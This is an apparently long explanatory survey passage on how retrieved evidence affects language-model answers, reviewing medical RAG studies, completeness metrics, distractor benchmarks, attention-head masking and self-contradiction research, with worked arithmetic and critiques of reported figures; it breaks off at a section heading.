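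Most chatbots provide links to their sources, but people seldom follow them. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every system tested. They were mostly satisfied with the answers, even from systems whose references were less accurate. People who do read the evidence may still misjudge it. In the study by Warren and colleagues, which removed the names of the sources, some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible.

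## Medical answers with and without retrieved passages

Readers with the evidence in front of them can check a statement against it, but they may not notice that a necessary fact is missing. A medical answer with no false sentences can still be dangerous if it leaves out a warning. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) counted missing facts as well as false ones. They had GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B each answer 200 medical queries, once with retrieved passages and once without. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,482 annotations of the passages and the 800 answers.

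On average, retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The experts judged each step of the pipeline separately, so readers can see where it went wrong. The paper first appeared in November 2025, and a December 2026 revision changed some figures and extended the tests of two repairs from two models to nine.

### Must-have statements

Half of the queries are patients' questions from *K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024), a dataset built from conversations on an online medical platform. Six doctors wrote the reference answers without using language models. Six other doctors split each answer into single statements, starting from GPT-4's proposed splits. They labelled a statement "must have" if an answer needs it to be medically accurate and "nice to have" if it is only supplementary.

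One reference answer covers the treatment of high blood pressure in people with diabetes. Its must-have statement is that the recommended treatment includes either an ACE inhibitor or an ARB (two classes of blood-pressure drug), but not both. Statements about which other drugs a patient can combine with each class are nice to have. An answer that named both classes but omitted "not both" would lack the must-have statement, even if everything in it were true.

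The other 100 queries are multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with an explanation by an expert. GPT-4o split these explanations into statements and chose the must-have ones. The two sets have 1,924 must-have statements in total. The K-QA doctors marked about 4.4 per answer, so the patients' questions probably account for less than a quarter of the total, and GPT-4o chose the rest. GPT-4o also wrote half of the answers under test. Its choices may favour facts that it tends to mention itself, which could help it in a comparison with Llama. Any such bias should matter much less in a comparison of one model's answers with and without retrieval.

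The experts decided whether a text fully supported, partly supported or did not support each statement. In one example from their training, a short text about the antidepressant escitalopram lists nausea, insomnia, fatigue and a few other side effects, and warns that antidepressants may increase suicidal thoughts in children.

| Statement to look for | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects include insomnia | Full support | The text lists insomnia |
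| Side effects include nausea, diarrhoea and constipation | Partial support | The text lists only nausea |
| The drug is not approved for children under 12 | No support | A warning about children is not a statement about approval |

If these were the must-have statements for a question and only full support counted, the text's completeness would be one third.

### What the search returned

The search covered PubMed, Wikipedia, 18 medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and StatPearls, a collection of articles for doctors preparing for exams. It returned 16 passages for each query. Checking every must-have statement against every passage took 30,784 judgements, more than a third of all the annotations.

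Only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of the queries none were. The passages supported 40.7% of the must-have statements (33% in the paper's first version), so the models had to supply most of the necessary facts from parametric knowledge. According to the first version, the search failed completely for 37% of the exam questions and 25% of the patients' questions. Kim and colleagues think the long medical histories in exam questions make the right passages harder to find.

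The study's standard for relevance was strict. In another training example, a passage describes how the heart drug digoxin changes the speed of electrical signals in the heart, while the statement to look for concerns the effect of a calcium channel blocker, a different kind of drug, on the same signals. The correct label is "no support", although many search engines would return the passage as a good match. Passages that contradict a statement get the same label. The 78% of passages that failed the test therefore include irrelevant, incomplete and conflicting evidence, and the study can't show which did the most harm.

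### What the models cited

The prompt told the models to cite references and allowed them to add sources from outside the 16 passages. The first version of the paper gives these averages.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| References per answer | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Relevant retrieved passages | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Irrelevant retrieved passages | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Sources from outside the passages | 0.5 | 1.7 |
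| Share of outside sources that could not be found | 13.3% | 77.2% |

About 41% of the passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, as were 43% of those Llama cited. Citing passages at random would have given about 22%, so both models did only modestly better than chance. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages available to it, and Llama cited just over a quarter.

Most of Llama's outside sources were untraceable, and many had invented titles or authors. By these figures, it produced about 1.3 untraceable references per answer, while GPT-4o produced about one in every 15 answers. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it required a formatted reference list even when the search found nothing useful.

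### False statements and missing facts

The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error was 68.0% without retrieval and 62.0% with it. Llama's share was 39.5% without retrieval and, in the first version's figures, fell by one percentage point with retrieval. The experts did not know which setup had produced each answer.

A single false statement makes an answer count as wrong, so small changes in the error rate have a large effect on this measure, as they did on the share of fully attributed explanations. With 15 independent statements per answer, lowering each one's chance of being true from 97.5% to 96.9% lowers the share of answers without errors from 68% to 62%. Longer answers would also lower that share, even if each statement were as reliable as before. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the share of true statements also fell, by 1.6 points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for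 Llama.

A drop of six points is also only 12 answers out of 200. Some answers probably improved with retrieval while others got worse. If 40 or more changed in total, a net loss of 12 would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It is safer to conclude that conventional retrieval did not make GPT-4o more accurate, which is still surprising because developers adopt retrieval mainly to improve accuracy.

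Llama's clearer loss was in completeness, which fell 5.3 points at the level of single statements. GPT-4o's completeness fell only 0.4 points in the first version.

Some of the errors came directly from the passages. GPT-4o correctly treated a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal without retrieval but called it abnormal with retrieval, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 that did not apply to the case. When asked for the safest amount of Advil to take at one time, it answered 400 mg, a dose that several retrieved studies had used for other purposes. The passages may have been accurate, but the model applied their numbers to questions they did not address.

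Other passages led the models to answer a different question. When asked "Is poison ivy contagious between people?", Llama described Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, because the search had returned pages about her. Without passages, both models correctly took "How long does this year's flu usually last?" to be about the illness, but with passages about past epidemics, they gave the length of the flu season. Such an answer can be faithful to its evidence, and even true, without answering the patient's question.

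### Association and cause

Llama's statements were true 94.0% of the time when they cited relevant passages and 85.3% of the time when they cited irrelevant ones. GPT-4o's figures in the first version were 97.1% and 95.2%. Most statements with an irrelevant citation were therefore true, but the cited passage did not support them.

This comparison does not prove that the irrelevant passages caused the errors. Obscure questions are likely to get poor search results, and the model is also more likely to answer them wrongly without any search. The exam questions had worse search results than the patients' questions, so part of the gap could exist because the exam questions were harder. An experimenter could determine whether irrelevant passages cause errors by giving the model the same question with relevant and then with irrelevant passages, as tests with planted distractors do.

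The completeness results come closer to showing a cause, because they compare the same facts with and without retrieval. When the 16 passages did not support a must-have statement, Llama included it in 46.7% of cases without retrieval and 39.4% with retrieval, so retrieval led it to omit some facts it could state unaided. The first version reports somewhat different values but the same pattern, and it also covers GPT-4o and the facts that the search did find.

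| Evidence for the must-have statement | GPT-4o without retrieval | GPT-4o with retrieval | Llama without retrieval | Llama with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% | 62.1% | 51.3% | 44.8% |

The top two rows separate facts by whether the model cited their evidence, which makes the effect of citation hard to isolate. A model is likely to cite a passage for a fact it includes and unlikely to cite one for a fact it leaves out, so many of the successes fall in the top row and many of the failures in the second. Some of the gain and some of the loss would therefore appear even if citing a passage had no effect on what the model wrote.

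The bottom row does not have this problem, because the search finished before the model wrote anything. The loss there is good evidence that adding the passages made Llama omit facts, but it does not show that the passages' irrelevance was the reason. Some of these queries also had relevant passages about other necessary facts, and Llama may have written about those instead. A model that treats its input as a guide to what belongs in the answer would also omit facts when given good passages that covered only part of the topic.

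The damage was much smaller than in the fact-checking test by Usmanova and colleagues, where poor passages more than halved the number of correct verdicts. One likely reason is that the medical prompt stated that the models "may" use the passages and gave them no option to answer that the evidence was insufficient, so they could fall back on what they already knew.

### Better queries and fewer passages

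Kim and colleagues tried two fixes, one for each weak step they had found. In the first, query reformulation, the model drafts an answer and uses it as the search query. A draft answer that flu symptoms usually last about a week has more in common with passages about the illness than with passages about epidemics. The risk is that if the draft contains the wrong diagnosis, the search will return passages about the wrong disease.

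The second repair, evidence filtering, uses another model to remove irrelevant passages before they reach the main model. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' relevance labels to answer "yes" or "no" for each passage. In the first version's tests, 59% of the passages it kept were relevant, and it kept 66% of the relevant ones. An average query had about 3.5 relevant and 12.5 irrelevant passages, so the filter would keep about 2.3 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant ones. GPT-4o without fine-tuning was more selective, but it discarded two thirds of the relevant passages.

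Reformulation also seemed to help the search. The filter accepted 32% of the 256 passages per query, up from 13%. But the filter is imprecise, since four in ten of the passages it accepts are irrelevant by the experts' standard.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama answered 67.2% correctly without retrieval and 66.0% with 16 passages from a conventional search. Filtering the passages or improving the search query raised the score to between 72% and 74%, and doing both raised it to 76.2%. Combining them helps because a filter can't add missing passages and a better query still retrieves some useless ones.

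The revised paper tested the combination on 2,374 questions from five benchmarks, using nine models from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.4. All nine had higher average accuracy with the repairs than with conventional retrieval. But the gains over no retrieval were generally smaller for stronger models, and the two strongest gained nothing.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let a be a model's accuracy without retrieval, g the share of its wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and b the share of its right answers that retrieval spoils. The change in accuracy is

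$$\Delta = (1-a)\,g - a\,b.$$

Suppose retrieval corrects 27% of a model's wrong answers and turns 3% of its right answers wrong. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 12 points, but one that starts at 90% gains nothing, because it has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to lose. Retrieval may also correct a smaller share of a strong model's wrong answers, since the model probably learned much of PubMed and Wikipedia in training, and the questions it still gets wrong may need careful reasoning more than another passage.

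GPT-4o's results in the first version fit this account. It gained nothing on the three benchmarks where it already scored between 86% and 93%, but it gained 6.6 points on MedXpertQA, a much harder benchmark where it started at about 29%. The benefit therefore depends on how many of the questions a model can already answer. A strong model might still gain from retrieval on rare diseases or on guidelines newer than its training data.

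Most of these results are scores for the final answer, and a model can choose the right option but explain it poorly. In a more realistic test, Kim and colleagues gave models the doctors' notes from 2,019 dermatology consultation records at two hospitals and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. They removed the part of each note that stated the diagnosis, which avoids the main flaw of the Full Fact experiment, where the articles contained the verdict. With the repairs, the share of cases in which Llama's first suggestion matched a recorded diagnosis rose by 10.5 points. Dermatologists also rated the suggestions for 40 of the cases without knowing which setup had produced them. The repaired version did somewhat better, but Kim and colleagues treat that result as exploratory.

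### Other lists of necessary facts

Must-have statements are expensive. Manes and colleagues spent about 450 hours and $29,500 on 201 answers, or nearly $150 per answer. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, had language models build the list instead, using a set of background texts. If A_in is the set of relevant facts from those texts that an answer contains and A_out the set that it lacks, the score is

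$$S = \frac{|A_{\text{in}}|}{|A_{\text{in}}| + |A_{\text{out}}|}.$$

They compared three ways of finding the two sets. The most laborious method splits the answer and the background texts into single facts, discards the irrelevant ones and tests pairs of facts for whether one implies the other. A fact from the texts counts as covered if something in the answer implies it, directly or through a chain of other facts. With R facts in the answer and C in the texts, this takes 2RC + C(C − 1) comparisons, or 1,470 for an answer with 10 facts and texts with 30.

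Another method turns the content into questions, answers each one twice, once from the answer and once from the texts, and compares the results. The simplest method gives a language model the query, the texts and the answer in one prompt and asks it to list the covered and missing facts.

The simplest method did best when people checked the results for 50 answers. Its lists were fully correct in 88% of cases, compared with 66% for the question-based method and 48% for the one that compares pairs of facts. Dejl and colleagues suggest that comparing isolated facts loses too much context. But the simplest method's accuracy depended more on the choice of language model, and it sometimes failed to recognise a reworded fact when the texts were long.

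They then scored five models' answers to 500 questions from Reddit, each with three background texts from a web search. gpt-oss-120b gave the most complete answers, which scored 0.83 with the simple method and 0.71 with the question method. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the least complete, which scored 0.73 and 0.66. Switching methods changed gpt-oss-120b's score by more than the gap between the best and worst models, probably because the question method produces a longer, more detailed list. Completeness scores from studies that use different lists therefore can't be compared.

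The source of the list matters even more when the evidence is noisy. Suppose a model receives only the snippet "The council closed three libraries in 2017" and repeats it as its explanation of the Eastmere claim. The explanation is 100% complete when scored against a list drawn from the snippet, but it lacks the total of twelve libraries and the conclusion that three is a quarter, which would both be on a list that a person wrote using the full article. Worse retrieval can thus shorten the list and raise the score. The method can also penalise a model for leaving out misinformation found in the texts, as Dejl and colleagues acknowledge. The medical study took its lists from reference answers, so they stayed the same whatever the search returned and could show what Llama omitted when its evidence was poor.

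Not every missing fact is equally serious. The labels "must have" and "nice to have" amount to weights of 1 and 0, and Manes and colleagues suggest that evaluators could use finer ones. If w_i is the importance of fact i, and c_i is 1 when the explanation contains it and 0 when it does not, then

$$\text{weighted completeness} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The explanation "The council closed some libraries in 2017 to save money" gives the year and the reason but omits the number of closures and the total. If all four facts count equally, it scores 2/4, or 50%. If the two missing numbers have a weight of 3 each and the other facts a weight of 1, it scores 2/8, or 25%. If only the two missing numbers are labeled must-have, it scores zero.

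Reference lists are less suitable for measuring hallucination. Manes and colleagues defined their hallucination rate as the number of statements in the doctors' answer that the model's answer contradicts, and found that retrieval lowered it. Under this definition, an invented side effect counts only if it conflicts with the doctors' answer. Kim and colleagues had experts judge the statements in the model's answer, except those that only repeated the question or added no medical content. This difference may help explain why retrieval reduced errors in the first study but not in the second, although the models and retrieval systems also differed.

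## Reasoning models given irrelevant or misleading documents

In the medical study, statements that cited irrelevant passages were false more often, but the questions behind them may have been harder. Researchers can rule this out by testing the same questions with and without added unhelpful text. The results of such experiments seem to conflict. In one, documents that resembled useful evidence more than halved a strong model's score on some tasks, while in another, random text made models slightly more accurate.

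### One question with four inputs

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) built NoisyBench, a benchmark of 2,766 questions from 11 datasets. They used it to test seven reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Three of the datasets test question answering from retrieved documents. The others cover logic, mathematics, science, social bias, self-preservation, self-awareness and customer-service tasks that require software tools.

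Each model answered every question under four conditions: no distractor, random documents, random chat histories and a hard negative. For the random conditions, Lee and colleagues drew either 100 documents from an unrelated collection or 20 conversations from real chatbot logs. Most distractors were over 12,000 tokens long.

The three retrieval datasets already contained hard negatives. For the other datasets, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote long documents that shared a question's topic and style but were not supposed to help answer it. A language model then checked that each document left the correct answer unchanged and did not contain or imply it. These checks removed only 2.7% of the examples.

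NoisyBench contains some flawed distractors. One question in the bias test names two parents, Noor and Miguel, and asks who strictly obeys their husband. The correct answer is that there is not enough information. The hard negative distractor tells stories about the same two people, and in one, Noor accepts the view of a man who seems to be her husband. The model answered "Noor" and cited the story. NoisyBench counts this as an error, but the answer is arguably faithful to the supplied text, because the distractor changed what the evidence supported.

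| Model | Distractor | SealQA | MultihopRAG | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | None | 65.6 | 84.0 | 87.3 |
| | Random documents | 65.1 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| | Hard negative | 64.0 | 33.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | None | 60.4 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| | Random documents | 51.2 | 41.0 | 69.0 |
| | Hard negative | 41.4 | 63.3 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 60.4 | 77.0 | 85.0 |
| | Random documents | 53.4 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
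| | Hard negative | 37.6 | 72.4 | 64.3 |

On the retrieval tasks, hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores by about 50 points on MultihopRAG and Musique, where a question usually requires facts from several documents, but by almost nothing on SealQA. The pattern for gpt-oss-120b was nearly the reverse. DeepSeek-R1 lost 29 points on MultihopRAG from random documents and only seven from hard negatives. The effect of a distractor therefore varies with the model and the task, and results from one model are weak evidence of how another will perform.

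Lee and colleagues describe most scores as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. They set k to 8 where a benchmark had no value of its own. With eight attempts, random guessing among four options would score 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. No model reached 90% on the four-option science questions, even without a distractor, so the scores look more like single-attempt accuracy.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, but poor search results also misled a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, in the fact-checking test by Usmanova and colleagues.

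### The 80% drop

The paper's abstract reports a drop of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models". That figure belongs to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the second smallest of the seven, and depends on the kind of average. Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean of the 11 scores:

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/x_i}.$$

A score near zero can dominate the harmonic mean because its reciprocal is very large. With hard negatives, this model's score on the customer-service tasks for an online shop fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the reciprocals of the other ten scores add up to only 0.49. The harmonic mean fell from 11/0.339 = 32.4 to 11/1.743 = 6.3, a drop of about 81%.

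The drop is smaller with the ordinary mean than with the harmonic mean. The 11 scores average 48.5 (533.2/11) without a distractor and 26.8 (294.7/11) with hard negatives, a drop of 45%. Leaving out the shop tasks and keeping the harmonic mean gives a drop of 51%. Gemini-2.5-Pro's reported drop of 38% becomes 29% with the ordinary mean. These losses are still large, but smaller than the four-fifths loss of ability that a reader who takes the abstract literally would expect from a leading model.

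The paper also overstates the harm from random text. With random documents, the bias test score fell from 94.0 to 90.0 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0 to 87.0 for DeepSeek-R1. The paper attributes drops to 60.5 and 33.7 to random distractors, but those scores came from tests with hard negatives, including documents like the stories about Noor.

### What the reasoning text shows

NoisyBench scores final answers, not explanations. Its grading prompt requires the judge model to reject any answer that contradicts itself, such as one that gives a total of eight players but lists seven. Some of the lost points may therefore come from self-contradictions, but the paper doesn't count these separately.

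Its published reasoning traces are more informative. One question asks for the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue. The model correctly finds a document that ranks Dell sixth in Texas, then mistakes passages about Tennessee for passages about Texas. It considers Fort Davis, the correct answer, after noting that a document gives the town's elevation. It then prefers Fort Stockton, and finally settles on Austin because Dell has its headquarters there. The model had found the evidence it needed, but it answered a question about Dell instead of the one about elevation.

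Lee and colleagues looked for such confusion more systematically. They generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the accuracy of the shorter and longer ones. Without distractors, answers with longer reasoning were more accurate on two datasets and less accurate on two. With hard negatives, they were less accurate on all four. Differences in question difficulty can't explain this result, because the comparison is between answers to the same question. But a model that has already made a mistake may write more as it tries to recover, so the mistake could be causing the extra length. Stopping the reasoning early would show whether longer reasoning itself lowers accuracy.

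Distractors more similar to the question also led to longer reasoning and lower accuracy. Longer distractors did not lengthen the output, which suggests that models used the extra tokens to reason about text that looked relevant.

To measure uncertainty, the researchers used entropy, which is low when a model gives one token nearly all the probability and high when it spreads the probability over many:

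$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v).$$

Here p_t(v) is the probability of token v at step t. Entropy rose steadily as the number of hard negatives increased to ten. But the final score uses only the ten most uncertain tokens, and a longer text has more chances to contain very uncertain ones, so some of the rise could come from length alone.

They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. In simple arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence about probabilities, Qwen3-4B gave that sentence more attention when it answered wrongly. This does not prove that attention caused the errors, because a model may also attend to a sentence while working out that it is irrelevant.

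### A reward for finding the useful passage

Telling models how to handle a large set of documents barely helped. Fine-tuning models on noisy examples usually made them worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the loss of abilities learned earlier. Reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward, worked better. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can also earn it by ignoring the documents and answering from parametric knowledge.

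They therefore added a second reward, called RARE, for identifying useful information. Some training examples contain distractors and a hint, which is a passage that gives background knowledge but does not state the answer. The model earns the reward if it copies or paraphrases the useful content between special markers in its reasoning. A judge model checks this by comparing the marked text with the known reference.

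| Model, tested with hard negatives | Untrained | Rewarded for the answer | Rewarded for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE added about two points to each harmonic mean. The paper's largest reported gain, from 35.7 to 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, appears to be an arithmetic error. The 11 scores in that row have a harmonic mean of 44.7, which reduces the improvement from 55% to 25%.

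The untrained scores are another reason for doubt. With hard negatives, Qwen3-30B scored 28.0 on MultihopRAG in the main results but 61.0 as the baseline for training, although the appendix lists the same model for both. That difference is far larger than any gain from RARE on this model.

RARE is attractive for explanations because it rewards a model for showing which evidence it used. Lee and colleagues report that the share of reasoning traces misled by distractors fell during training. However, the text a model marks as evidence may not be evidence. In a published example from a physics question, the marked text contains what seems to be the model's own calculation, including the final answer.

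### From an irrelevant sentence to a weaker answer

Only an intervention can show whether the text a model attends to affects its answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) changed the computation inside five small models to find out how irrelevant text affects an answer. They put short texts before the phrase "The capital of Germany is" and measured the logit of "Berlin", which is the raw score the model gives that token before converting all scores to probabilities.

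| Text before the phrase | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers did almost as much damage as a false statement about the capital. If "Berlin" starts with a probability of 90% and the other logits stay the same, lowering its logit by 2.3 reduces its probability to about 47%.

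The sentence left intact the information that the network attaches to the word "Germany". The network also attached information to "Computers". Attention heads, which move information between tokens, then copied words from the sentence to the last position, where the model predicts the next token. Other heads, which select answers of the right type, gave unrelated text only about 1% of their attention.

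The damage appeared in a different group, which Kukreja and colleagues call intrusion heads. They ranked every head by the score

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i \max(0,\; d_i^{\text{clean}} - d_i^{\text{noisy}}),$$

where a_i is the head's attention to the irrelevant text in example i and d_i is its direct contribution to the logit of the correct answer. A head scores highly if it attends to the irrelevant text and supports the correct answer less than it would without that text.

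The output of such a head has a part P from the irrelevant text and a part U from everything else. P made words such as "Computers" more likely but had almost no direct effect on "Berlin". Support for "Berlin" fell because U became weaker. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so any attention to the irrelevant text must be taken from elsewhere. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of it came from the marker at the start of the text rather than from the question. The main loss of support was in what the heads read from the last position, which earlier layers may already have altered.

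Kukreja and colleagues then stopped about ten intrusion heads, roughly 1% of all heads, from reading the supplied context at the last position. If a head had given the context a share a of its attention, this changes its output by

$$-P + \frac{a}{1-a}\,U.$$

The edit removes P and strengthens U. With a = 0.2, U grows by 25%.

They tested this mask on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of questions with supporting passages, adding irrelevant text to each. Recovery is the share of the accuracy lost to the added text that the mask restores. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 68% to 18% with eight extra paragraphs and rose to 47% with the mask, a recovery of 58%.

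| Test | Recovery with about 10 heads masked | With 20 heads masked | With the clean internal state restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC (mathematics) | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC (mathematics) | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA (biomedical abstracts) | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Mean | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking more heads helped less, probably because the larger set included heads that also read useful evidence. The last column shows results after replacing the network's internal state at the last position with its state from a run without the distractor. This reverses almost all of the damage, but it is not a practical fix, because anyone who can run the model without the distractor can delete the distractor instead.

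The gains from the mask were uneven. An appendix gives a recovery of 45.3% for PubMedQA, which would lower the overall mean to about 52%. With two irrelevant abstracts, Mistral-7B fell from 86% to 58% on PubMedQA, and the mask had no effect. With four, it also scored 58%, but the mask raised this to 79%.

A larger problem is that the measured effect of masking is too small to explain the 29-point gain on HotpotQA. On the simple factual prompts, short irrelevant texts lowered the correct answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by 1.45 on average, and masking ten heads raised it by only 0.009. The mask may be doing something else on HotpotQA. The main tests also used models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and none were reasoning models.

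### Too much copying or too little

*ReDeEP* (2024) traces hallucination in retrieval systems to a different imbalance, between what a model copies from the supplied context and what it adds from parametric knowledge. On this account, a model given the Eastmere article might still write "four libraries" because the article's "three" has too little influence. The method detects hallucinations by measuring this balance. The version that scores longer stretches of text had an AUC between 0.73 and 0.82 for three models on RAGTruth.

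The two accounts are compatible because *ReDeEP* is about evidence that a model should have used, while Kukreja and colleagues studied text it should have ignored. But their remedies could conflict. Making a model copy more would help it keep "three" from the article, but it could also make it copy a number from a report on the next town's libraries. The masking experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the models' answers, whereas a detector can succeed with signals that accompany hallucinations without causing them.

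### Random text that did no harm

*Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* reports experiments in which adding random text seemed to help models answer multiple-choice questions. The models received a document that supported the correct answer, either alone or with one kind of noise. The table gives average accuracy over seven datasets.

| Input | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 51.6% | 43.0% |
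| Correct document | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| With off-topic documents | 88.7% | 86.6% |
| With strings of random words | 89.9% | 88.1% |
| With related documents that lack the answer | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| With counterfactual documents | 45.6% | 34.0% |

Counterfactual documents made both models less accurate than they were with no documents, even though the correct document was still in the input. Random words raised accuracy by two or three points.

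In a further test of eight models on one dataset, adding random words raised average accuracy by 7.5 points. Most of that gain came from Llama2-13B, which rose from 29.3% to 72.3%; the other seven models gained an average of 2.4 points. Llama2-13B had been given the correct document, so its initial score may have been low because the grading software couldn't read its answers. The random words may have changed the format of those answers more than the model's understanding.

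This study also checked the reasoning text directly, which is rare. People compared outputs with and without the harmless kinds of noise on 100 examples from each of seven datasets. On average, they found the reasoning clearer with noise in 37 examples per dataset, clearer without it in 31, and similar in the rest. The difference in totals, roughly 259 against 217, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

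The results conflict less with NoisyBench than they first appear to, since random documents lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores by at most three points on NoisyBench's retrieval tasks. The two differ more on related documents without the answer, which lowered scores by one to three points here and lowered Gemini's by about 50 on two NoisyBench datasets. The question format probably explains some of this difference. Each question here had four options: the correct answer, two invented alternatives and "Uncertain". If a related document suggested some other wrong name, the model could not choose it, but a model writing a free-form explanation could.

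### Answers without enough evidence

A distractor can also do harm when the input contains no answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated this case from cases where a model overlooks good evidence. They call a context sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question. The snippet "The council closed three libraries in 2017" is insufficient for the Eastmere claim, but adding the original total of twelve makes it sufficient. A false article about six closures would also be sufficient, because the definition does not require the answer to be true.

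They found that models refused fewer questions when given documents. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is desirable, since many of the documents contained the answer. Claude's 52% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's accuracy scores, which show that it answered at least half of the questions correctly on all three datasets.

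A set of 115 difficult questions gives clearer evidence, because people had labelled whether each context was sufficient.

| Model | Context | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
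| | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

Insufficient evidence made wrong answers far more common for Gemini and Claude but hardly changed the rate for GPT-4o. Only 52 questions had insufficient contexts, so each wrong answer changes the rate by about two percentage points. Joren and colleagues count every wrong answer as a hallucination, so they are measuring factuality. They did not check whether the documents supported the text around a correct answer.

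Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would lose many correct answers. On the three larger datasets, leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose contexts an automatic rater judged insufficient, sometimes through parametric knowledge and sometimes by guessing between two options. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. Among the questions the model answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%.

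They also tried to teach a smaller model, Mistral 7B, to refuse by fine-tuning it on 2,000 examples, 400 of which had insufficient contexts and "I don't know" in place of the answer. On Musique, its refusals fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. More than half of the Musique contexts they rated were insufficient, so many of the other 1,600 examples probably paired an insufficient context with a definite answer. Those examples would have taught the model to answer without support, as unsupported targets do in the older account of hallucination.

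## Contradictions within an answer and between its sources

Conflicting sources could lead a model to contradict itself, but models also contradict themselves when they write from memory. A researcher has to know how often they do so from memory before judging the effect of conflicting sources.

### Two sentences about the same fact

Mündler, He and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of self-contradiction in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, first posted in May 2023. They had models write open-ended texts without any supplied documents. For each sentence, they gave the model only the text that came before it and asked for another sentence about the same fact. They then prompted a language model to judge whether the two sentences contradicted each other. For 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, the two did.

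Checking an answer for contradictions doesn't require a reference text. If one sentence gives the number of libraries a council closed as three and another gives it as four, at least one is false. This is useful because a reference often doesn't exist. Online text was not enough to settle 35.2% of ChatGPT's self-contradictions. The check does not identify which sentence is false, and both are wrong if the council closed six libraries.

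Consistent answers can also be false. If a model gives answer k with probability p_k each time, the chance that two independent answers differ is

$$1 - \sum_k p_k^2.$$

If a model answers "three" 70% of the time, "four" 20% and "six" 10%, two independent answers have a 46% chance of disagreeing. If it gives the same wrong number 95% of the time and the right one 5%, the chance falls to 9.5%. Comparing two answers therefore exposes errors that vary between answers but mostly misses those the model repeats consistently, such as a popular myth learned in training.

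The 17.7% figure is closer to how often two people who ask about the same fact would get incompatible answers. It is not the share of sentences that contradict something else in the finished text, because the model wrote the second sentence separately, without seeing the first, and that second sentence does not appear in the text. In ordinary writing, a model can look back at what it has already written.

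To repair a text, Mündler and colleagues had a language model rewrite the original sentence without the conflicting information, which removed up to 89.5% of the self-contradictions. They designed the repair to keep texts fluent and informative, but it can make an explanation consistent by removing the fact that the verdict depends on. For example, if two sentences disagree about whether the council closed three libraries or four, deleting the number leaves "The council closed libraries in 2017."

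### Consistency errors in long stories

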